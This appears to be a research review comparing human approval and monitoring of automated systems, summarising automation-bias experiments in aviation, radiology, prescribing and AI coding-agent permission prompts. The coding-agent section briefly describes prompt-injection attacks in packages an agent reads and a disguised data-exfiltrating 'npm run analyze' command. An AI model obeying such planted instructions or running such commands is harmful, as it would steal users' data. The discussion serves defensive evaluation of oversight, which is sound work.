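This experiment is strong evidence that requiring approval does not prevent automation bias. More than a third of the approvers accepted a wrong diagnosis, while all but one of the unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The researchers had expected more automation to cause more of these errors, but the differences between the three aids were not statistically significant. But with only 14 approvers, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 13% to 65%, so the experiment could have failed to detect a large difference between the aids.

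Approval did change how people checked the diagnoses. The approvers took about 21 seconds to settle on a diagnosis, compared with about 28 in the other two aided groups, even though all three aids gave the same diagnoses. For the most complex faults, a full check required trying control actions to tell two possible causes apart, and the approvers tended to skip that step. They probably got out of the habit of operating the controls because the aid did it for them.

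More checking might not have helped much. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it moved on as quickly as usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The attention account predicts this kind of error for approvers. These findings also mean that a platform can't verify careful review by recording whether moderators opened each post.

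In the second experiment, all 88 students used the approval aid. It gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end. Nine of the 44 students (20%) who had not seen an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (5%) who had. Seeing one early failure therefore seems to have prevented most of these errors. The students' trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check more thoroughly.

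When the simulation stopped, the researchers asked the students what they had just seen. Five of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. The fifth knew what the readings said and followed the aid anyway. Most of these errors therefore came from a lack of attention rather than a deliberate decision to trust the machine over the evidence.

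Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five. If people learn to check less the longer nothing goes wrong, as the attention account predicts, they may need more than the two hours this experiment lasted. Manzey and colleagues note that in real workplaces such habits develop over months or years.

The broader research on degrees of automation also does not show whether approval or monitoring is better. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at handling failures. This decline was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. Automation selects actions under both approval and monitoring, so the finding is a reason to expect problems with both.

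### Being allowed to change the proposal

People who approve a system's proposals may be able to change them, or only to accept or reject them. Dao, Brandt and colleagues summarise a 2009 experiment in *Conflict Resolution Automation and Pilot Situation Awareness*, in which pilots had to avoid other aircraft in two-minute scenarios. The pilots had lower situation awareness when they could evaluate the computer's route but not modify it than when they could revise it or had to work out a route themselves. Their situation awareness did not differ between the last two conditions.

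Dao and colleagues then ran longer flights of about 80 minutes and analysed data from seven pilots. In one condition the pilots were responsible for avoiding most conflicts with other aircraft, and in another an automated system on the ground handled most of them. The pilots took about 14 seconds to answer questions about their situation when they were responsible and about 17 seconds when the automation was. They answered 84% of the questions correctly in the first condition and 79% in the second, but this difference was not significant.

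The researchers concluded that pilots are more aware when they stay involved in decisions. However, they had also switched off the pilots' conflict-detection tool in the automated condition, so the pilots may have answered more slowly because they had less information on their screens, whatever their role. The experiment did not measure whether pilots noticed wrong decisions by the automation.

Being involved does not guarantee better decisions either. In an experiment with 292 participants, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts made them more willing to use it but made the final forecasts less accurate. The experiment compared adjustment with handing the decision over completely, not approval with monitoring. It does show in practice, as the worked example did in theory, that people who may overrule a fairly accurate system can add more errors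 than they remove. An organisation that introduces human review to make an automated system more acceptable could succeed in that aim but also make its decisions worse.

### How much the comparisons can support

Few of these experiments included both arrangements.

| Study | Participants | Approval condition | Monitoring condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
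| Ruff and colleagues, in Vincenzi | 16 in each of two experiments | Yes | Yes, but most people answered before the deadline |
| Reynolds | 24 | Yes | Yes, but people typically answered before the deadline |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 | No, only advice on scheduling | Yes |
| Manzey and colleagues | 56 and 88 | Yes | No |
| Kenny and Fern | 6 | No | Yes, but the automation made no mistakes |
| Dao and colleagues | 7 | No | Partly, with different tools in each role |

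The only direct evidence that approval works better than monitoring comes from the 12 operators in the 2002 study. Later experiments with both conditions did not reproduce the advantage, but they don't show that the two arrangements are equivalent, because their monitors chose to answer nearly everything.

These experiments support only the narrower claim that people tend to answer, whether or not the system would have acted without them, when they have few enough items to answer each one and sessions last about a quarter of an hour. In those conditions, the choice between approval and monitoring makes little difference. Ruff's team thought that people might let the automation act more often in longer sessions, as their vigilance declined. None of the experiments tested how monitors decide which items to look at when they face thousands of removals and can't answer them all.

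A convincing test would need far more people. Suppose the true rates of accepting a wrong output were 36% under one arrangement and 50% under the other, like the lowest and highest rates among Manzey's aided groups. If each person saw a single wrong output, an experiment would need roughly 190 people per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use fewer people by showing each of them many wrong outputs, but that would make errors more common, which could make people check more carefully.

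## Experiments on approving items one at a time

Few experiments include both approval and monitoring, so most of the evidence on approval comes from studies of approval alone. In these studies, researchers show people wrong proposals and count how many they approve. The counts vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers set up the task.

### Pilots who had to consent

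Air traffic controllers direct flights by issuing clearances, such as an instruction to descend to a particular altitude. Around 2000, engineers expected to send clearances to the cockpit as digital messages that the aircraft's computers could carry out once the pilot agreed. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well that consent would work in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents, each with a different problem that the pilot should have caught. The pilots often missed the problem, especially when time was short, and so let the automation go ahead.

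Some of the problems were in the clearance itself. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, call these goal conflicts. The clearance might violate another flight restriction or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots were particularly bad at noticing these conflicts and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

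In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) describes flight computers that delete the altitude restrictions stored for an approach when the pilot selects a different runway. This makes sense if the plane will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects it to meet the restrictions. Pilots tend to check the instruments they expect to change, so they often miss the deletion. Similarly, a moderator might approve the removal of a post without realising that the system will also suspend the account.

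When clearances loaded into the flight computer automatically, pilots were also less likely to notice one of the goal conflicts, an instruction to descend to an altitude above them, because they knew less about the current state of their aircraft. When the plane then climbed, they were slow to correct it or tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. Olson cites another simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to spot an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

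*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation, links these pilots' poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. Excessive trust in the machine is therefore too simple an explanation for the misses, and a pilot who accepted an impossible clearance may instead have trusted the controller too much. Rarity doesn't explain the misses well either, since every descent contained a conflict.

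Pilots in the *Automation management strategies* survey nevertheless preferred approval because it gave them control, although 78.2% had at some point been surprised by what their automation did. Approval lets pilots decide whether an action starts, but this control is worth less if they misunderstand what the action will be. They may have sensed part of this problem, because their preference moved towards monitoring when time was short, which is also when approval worked worst in the simulator. But Olson and Sarter tested only approval, so their results can't show whether pilots who only monitored would have caught more.

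### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Software developers who use coding agents now do a similar job at a much faster pace. These AI systems write and test software by running commands on the developer's computer, and many ask for permission before they run a command. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks the commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people check commands.

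A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

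Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected six that auto mode allowed, which implies that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Testers stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that got past auto mode, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. So if a person had to approve everything auto mode let through, the combined catch rate would rise only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Signal detection theory predicts that a weak reviewer adds little to a strong one, and these testers added even less because they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode.

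Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit probably explains part of the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. After 50 prompts, their rejection rate for dangerous commands was close to the 3% rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts of any kind in real sessions.

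The 13.6% figure could be too high or too low for real work. The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session. The experiment also had no group of testers who simply judged whether each command was dangerous, so its results can't distinguish people who didn't recognise the danger from people who didn't read the prompt.

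The 89% also needs some caution, because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. Anthropic also makes the product and had an interest in showing that the new default was safer. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

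Anthropic compared people who approve commands with a machine that screens them, but it did not test human monitors. That is the biggest gap in this evidence for choosing between approval and monitoring. A developer who watched the agent work and could interrupt it might have done better or worse than either.

### A game in which a third of the commands were threats

Players of a browser game approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, and scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 runs. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player caught about 66% of them, nearly five times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

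The two figures measure different things:

| | Anthropic's experiment | Browser game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| What people knew | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | That some commands were threats |
| Main task | A coding study, with permission prompts along the way | Judging commands |
| Type of danger | Clearly dangerous | From obvious to ambiguous |
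| Stakes | A test environment | Points, lost for approving threats and for blocking safe commands |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | About 66% |

Error prevalence could produce a gap of this size even if the two groups were equally good at recognising danger. Consider a hypothetical reviewer who has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and thinks approving a dangerous command is as bad as rejecting a harmless one. If 34% of commands are dangerous, the optimal criterion (β*) is about 1.9, and under the usual bell-curve assumption the reviewer catches 75% of them. If one command in 50 is dangerous, β* is 49 and the same reviewer catches only 17%.

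That doesn't excuse the testers, because the two mistakes are not equally bad in practice. If approving a dangerous command did 49 times as much harm as rejecting a harmless one, this reviewer's best criterion would return to 1, and they should catch 84% of dangerous commands even when only one command in 50 is dangerous. A developer who could lose a production database has good reason to be at least that cautious, while a paid tester working in a disposable environment has much less reason.

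The contrast is sharper for obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. Players missed only 11.7% of these, which are probably the closest match to the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Testers approved 86.4% of those. This suggests that many testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it, but the evidence is limited because the players chose to play and some had probably played before.

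Players did much worse when the command looked harmless. They approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat. That command runs a script stored elsewhere in the project, so its text gives only the script's name. The game's history log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that stole data or ran hostile code. Willison describes a similar attack, in which a malicious software package tells the agent to first download some files with a program that steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. A moderator faces the same problem when only the earlier messages in a conversation would show whether a post is a threat.

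The high catch rate also came with many blocked safe commands. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but in only 20.8% did they do so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. They blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. At the other extreme, 7% approved everything. Miss rates fell over the first few commands of a run and rose again towards the end, though scalex.dev notes that players may have been rushing to finish before time ran out.

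### Radiologists given wrong ratings

A doctor who reads a scan with AI advice is like an approver, because the advice has no effect until the doctor acts on it. Doctors also make mistakes without AI, so only a comparison with unaided doctors shows how many errors the advice caused.

A widely reported experiment from 2023 had no such comparison. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast scans. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. A press release from RSNA, the society that published the experiment, gives the size of each group (*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023).

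| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong labels. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a rating that was too high, which is equivalent to accepting a false flag.

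These drops don't measure automation bias alone, because the radiologists never rated the mammograms without advice. Some of the 12 may have been hard anyway, and correct advice probably raised the radiologists' scores on the others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the experiment has strong internal validity but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

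In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme examine 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a real commercial AI system. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 false alarms. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

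False prompts had the opposite effect from what automation bias predicts. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the cases with false prompts when they worked without AI and 39% when they used it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did when the AI displayed three false prompts. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false prompts but trust the AI when it marks nothing.

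The readers may instead have become less willing to call anything suspicious by the second round, which would lower both their catch rate and their false alarms. The experiment can't rule this out because every reader worked without AI first. However, the readers fixated on points in the missed cancers slightly less often with AI (0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47), which fits the idea that they searched less.

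For approvers, wrong prompts matter more than missing ones, and they clearly misled readers in another experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience protected readers much more here than in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, though with only nine readers, one or two individuals could have made the difference.

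AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI and later with it. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of the altered cases. The least experienced did so in 41.7% and the most experienced in 30.0%.

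Some of those answers would have been wrong anyway. Without AI, the radiologists were wrong on about 14% of the mammograms with unaltered ratings. If they would have been wrong as often on those with altered ratings, and always in the direction of the altered rating, the advice would account for about 22 percentage points.

The same experiment included a more direct test, in which the radiologists recorded their own ratings of other altered cases before seeing the AI's. In 33.9% of those cases, they changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one. Difficulty alone can't explain these errors, since the radiologist had already given the right answer. Forming an opinion first also seems to have done little to prevent them.

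### Wrong advice on diagnosis and treatment

Automation bias can look much smaller when an experiment also measures how often people err without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Where the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its predictions made the right decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians without AI on the same kinds of decisions. The wrong advice therefore added about 12 percentage points to an error rate that was already 38%.

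In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. Averages like these combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so a large overall gain can hide errors that wrong advice caused.

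Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), looked for such errors and found automation bias "in its purest form" about 7% of the time. Unlike the pilots' misses, these errors did not become more frequent under time pressure, but they seemed to become worse. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

Advice that was often wrong did not lower physicians' overall performance in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases, with advice on all but one. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation, although following the recommendation every time would have given only 31.8%. The improvement was not statistically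 significant (p = 0.077).

Physicians given AI advice chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% among unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Being able to adjust the advice helped them when it was poor. They tended to choose a neighbouring option, such as a different amount of fluid, and those choices were much more often optimal than ones further away. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. A moderator who can only remove a post or leave it up has no neighbouring option, so this result may not carry over to simple approval.

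Training in the limits of AI doesn't reliably prevent errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The half who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while the half who received deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

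This trial had no unaided group, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped one group rather than because bad advice hurt the other. The adjusted gap of 14 percentage points is also an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the gap on those was about 28 points.

The next table shows how much error each experiment can attribute to the advice.

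| Experiment | Unaided comparison | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | None | Unknown |
| Taib and colleagues | Same readers and cases, always before AI | Sensitivity 32 points lower when the AI missed a cancer; fewer false alarms when it gave a false prompt |
| Aneurysm experiment | Same readers and cases | 40 points more false alarms among inexperienced readers, no change among very experienced ones |
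| Pesapane's experiment | Same readers and cases | A correct rating changed to a wrong one in 33.9% of cases where the AI's rating came second |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Same clinicians, different patients | 12 points more wrong decisions |
| Guo and colleagues | Same pathologists and cases | Not shown by the overall accuracy, which was 8.5 points higher with AI |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Performance with and without AI | Automation bias in about 7% |
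| Sivaraman and colleagues | One unaided case per physician | No significant change, with a mix of good and poor advice |
| ChatGPT trial | None; the control group received correct advice | Unknown |

Most of these experiments used far more wrong advice than a useful system would give. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and on nearly half of the cases in Taib and colleagues'. Frequent errors may have made doctors more cautious, so they might follow a wrong rating more often in practice. But wrong ratings would also be rarer and affect fewer patients. If the AI were wrong on 2% of decisions, and wrong advice raised the error rate on those decisions by 12 percentage points, as it did for Jabbour and colleagues, the overall error rate would rise by about a quarter of a point. To offset this, correct advice would only have to lower the error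 rate on the other 98% by about a quarter of a point.

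## Experiments on monitoring and on problems the system does not flag

A reviewer working through an approval queue is shown every proposal but isn't alerted to faults the system missed. People who monitor a system, or who assume all is well when it raises no flag, therefore have to find such faults themselves. Many experiments on how well they do this come from aviation, and they use displays on which anyone who looks can see the fault.

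### Watching software that usually fixes the fault

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and checked for faults missed by software that monitored four gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the software normally lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also to catch any fault the software missed.

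Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The software caught 14 in every block for some participants and nine in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine.

People with consistent software did about as well as people with varying software in the first block, but significantly worse in every later block. The varying group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the consistent group's stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped catching anything. The consistent group then improved, but still did worse than the varying group.

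The group whose software varied did no worse on the joystick or fuel tasks, so the others gained nothing measurable by neglecting the gauges. This is good evidence that they checked the gauges too little. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a view of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way.

More surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the consistent software missed two or seven faults per block. The prevalence effect predicts that people miss more faults when faults are rare. But each version of the software had only a few users, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference.

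*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a later account, covers two experiments with 40 people in total. It reports that the consistent group fell behind after about 20 minutes, and that people who only had to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having another task. A moderator who monitors automatic removals while answering user reports is more at risk of missing mistakes than one who only monitors removals, at least over half-hour sessions.

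In these experiments the software's mistake was always a failure to act. The 1992 report also describes an experiment in which software took over one of the three tasks and sometimes did it slightly badly, for example by letting the target drift or switching off a pump late. Monitoring that software is closer to watching a classifier remove posts. Participants reported 50% of these slips when the software did the tracking, 40% when it watched the gauges and 25% when it managed the fuel. These figures are rough because participants reported the slips from memory afterwards and could not correct them.

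### Air traffic controllers who only watch

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed letting pilots choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, with air traffic controllers watching and stepping in when necessary. *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001) tested how this would affect controllers. The same controllers handled the same simulated traffic in both roles, with the map rotated and the aircraft renamed. As active controllers, they looked for potential conflicts between aircraft and resolved them. As monitors, they only clicked a button when they spotted a potential conflict.

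According to an unsigned summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), the controllers missed 65% of potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic. Whether they were actively controlling or only monitoring made no significant difference to how many they missed, but they noticed the others later when monitoring, giving about 197 seconds' warning instead of 251. Monitors were almost two minutes slower in heavy traffic but no slower in moderate traffic. These figures are best treated as approximate, since the number of controllers is 14 in the summary and 18 in the paper's abstract.

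In an experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, found a similar pattern using a different measure, how quickly controllers answered questions about the traffic. Controllers who were actively directing traffic answered about equally quickly when it was moderate and when it was heavy. Those who only monitored it were slower, and they became much slower when traffic was heavy. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions.

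The monitors did not notice this decline. They found the work easier and rated their awareness of the situation as highly as when they were in control. A platform that relied on its moderators to report when they were losing track of the removals might therefore not learn of the problem until something went wrong.

Neither experiment tested people approving flags, because the active controllers made the decisions themselves. The results show what people lose when they stop doing a job, and someone who approves flags has already stopped doing much of it. Trust in a machine also cannot explain the delays that Metzger and Parasuraman found, because their monitors were watching traffic in which pilots kept their own aircraft apart.

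### An aid that sometimes stays silent

In the flight experiments that Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier at NASA, people did the work themselves with help from an aid, so they were not strictly monitors. The experiments still measure what happens when people come to depend on prompts. The first experiment compared 80 students with and without the aid.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
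| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 handled correctly (94%) | 71.9 handled correctly (82%) |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong directive from the aid | 3.92 directives followed (65%) | No directive to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The aid helped students with about 11 of the events it announced correctly. It hurt them on about two of the events it failed to announce and about four of those where it gave a wrong directive, for a net gain of about five events. At these rates, an aid that made both kinds of mistake equally often would stop being useful once it was wrong on about a fifth of events. The aid in the experiment was wrong on 12%. The limit may be higher than a fifth, because people might check a worse aid more carefully.

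All but one of the aided students followed at least one wrong directive, and 23% followed all six. On average, they estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving directives, when it was right 94% of the time in each. So people can fail to check a system even when they underestimate its accuracy.

Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who felt the aid had taken responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, which suggests that holding people accountable might help. These are only correlations, and students may have reported more wrong directives because they had checked more of them.

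### Adding a second person

Skitka's second experiment tested an obvious remedy, having two people watch. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all with the aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the displays and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties.

Across all the crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives (54%). Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, and the average would fall from 1.85 to about 0.6. This experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference that large, but it could have failed to detect a smaller benefit of perhaps half an event.

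The second student had other work to do, and each member of a pair could leave the checking to the other. A companion experiment at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it did not compare them with pilots working alone. Neither experiment shows that a second check is useless when two people work separately instead of sharing a screen, as when two moderators judge a post without seeing each other's answers. The AI Act requires separate checks by two people for remote biometric identification.

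Skitka also varied the instructions. Students told only that they could check the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement, and adding the word "Verify" to every directive did not help either. Students taught about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes followed 2.59, a significant reduction but still 43% of the wrong directives.

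None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. This is unsurprising for the prompt to verify directives, which can appear only when the aid gives a directive. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate".

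### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Alerts that warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions can fail in both ways. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student entered prescriptions for nine fictional patients. For each patient, one of the listed drugs was clearly unsafe and the others were safe.

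For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it correctly warned about the unsafe drug. For the remaining three, it did not flag the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a drug reference, which students could open from the alert.

| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
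|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The wrong alerts increased both errors. Students missed the unsafe drug almost half the time even without alerts, and the faulty software raised that rate by about 29 percentage points. They rarely withheld the safe drug without a false alert, so the software caused nearly all of those errors, raising the rate by about 57 points.

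The first of these effects is hard to interpret because the missing alert and the false alert always occurred together. Students may have prescribed the unsafe drug because the software did not flag it. The false alert may also have distracted them from the rest of the list, or led them to think the software was checking properly. A system that missed errors but raised no false alerts might have done less harm.

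The alert's design could also have encouraged students to withhold the safe drug, because they had to give a reason for overriding the alert but not for removing a drug. A moderation tool that requires a written reason for rejecting a flag, but not for approving one, would create the same imbalance.

The students made these errors even though prescribing was their only task, whereas people who only had to watch gauges did very well in the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. Interrupting the students, or giving them longer case histories with more drugs, made no significant difference. One likely reason people did better with gauges is that they can see at a glance when a gauge is in the red zone, but have to look up whether a drug combination is dangerous. If so, moderators could show automation bias on posts that are hard to judge, even when nothing distracts them. But few of the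 students had any training in electronic prescribing, and the software was wrong for half of the patients for whom it gave alerts. Experienced doctors might know more of the answers without looking them up, though they might also have learned to click through alerts.

### Whether false alarms or misses do more damage

Researchers disagree about whether a system's false alarms or its misses harm the person's own performance more. In one account, false alarms are worse because people notice them, whereas a miss goes unnoticed unless someone is already looking. That would fit Dixon and colleagues' finding that false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance.

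*Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) reviews the early experiments. The clearest evidence came from Dixon and Wickens, whose participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an alarm. In a 2003 experiment the alarm was 67% reliable. For some participants its errors were all false alarms, and for others they were all misses. People whose alarm gave false alarms detected fewer system failures than people whose alarm missed failures or people with no alarm. People whose alarm missed failures did worse at finding targets, apparently because they spent more time watching the gauges.

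False alarms made people slow or unwilling to act on alarms, and misses took their attention away from other work. A researcher who measured only the response to system failures would therefore conclude that false alarms were worse, while one who measured only the search for targets would conclude that misses were worse.

Driving experiments gave conflicting results. In one, drivers with a collision warning prone to false alarms drove faster than those whose warning missed obstacles, presumably because they expected it to warn them of anything dangerous. In another, false alarms made drivers slow down unnecessarily, while misses had no significant effect. A third found that a system with many false alarms reduced drivers' earnings more than one with a few misses. But the system with many false alarms was right about 70% of the time and the other about 90%, so the difference in accuracy could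 explain the result. Sanchez also points out that several of these experiments did not specify the consequences of each error for the driver.

A later experiment weakens the case that false alarms are generally worse. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, had people screen simulated baggage alone or with an aid prone to either false alarms or misses. A points system encouraged some participants to report targets readily and others to be cautious. People with the miss-prone aid were faster to report a target when there was one. Overall, though, false alarms and misses did not generally differ in their effects on accuracy or response times. People also did not tend to agree more with an aid that shared their bias toward or against reporting targets.

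Baggage screening is closer to moderation than flying a drone is, because the screener examines one item after another and can judge each without the aid. But screeners see every bag, so they are most like moderators who see every post. A moderator who sees only flagged posts cannot react to a miss unless they hear about it some other way, while each false flag gives them a reason to doubt the next flag. False flags may therefore matter more than misses in an approval queue, even if the two do equal damage in baggage screening.

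A person's background may also matter. In Sanchez's experiments with a simulated farm vehicle that had a collision alarm, people who had driven such vehicles were less likely to rely on the alarm than people who had not. Recent errors also lowered trust more than earlier ones. A moderator's trust in a classifier may therefore depend more on its last few mistakes than on its average accuracy.

### When a monitor should step in

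None of these experiments asked people to review a system's past actions and reverse the wrong ones, as a moderator does with a list of removals. The experiment on drone operators with a veto over weapons came closer, but only three people had the veto. Most of the others measured whether people notice a problem or follow bad advice, but a monitor who notices something odd still has to decide whether it justifies taking over.

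In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) argue that the decision to intervene is hard whenever it is made. A monitor who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong and may disrupt a system that would have worked without help, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to use it.

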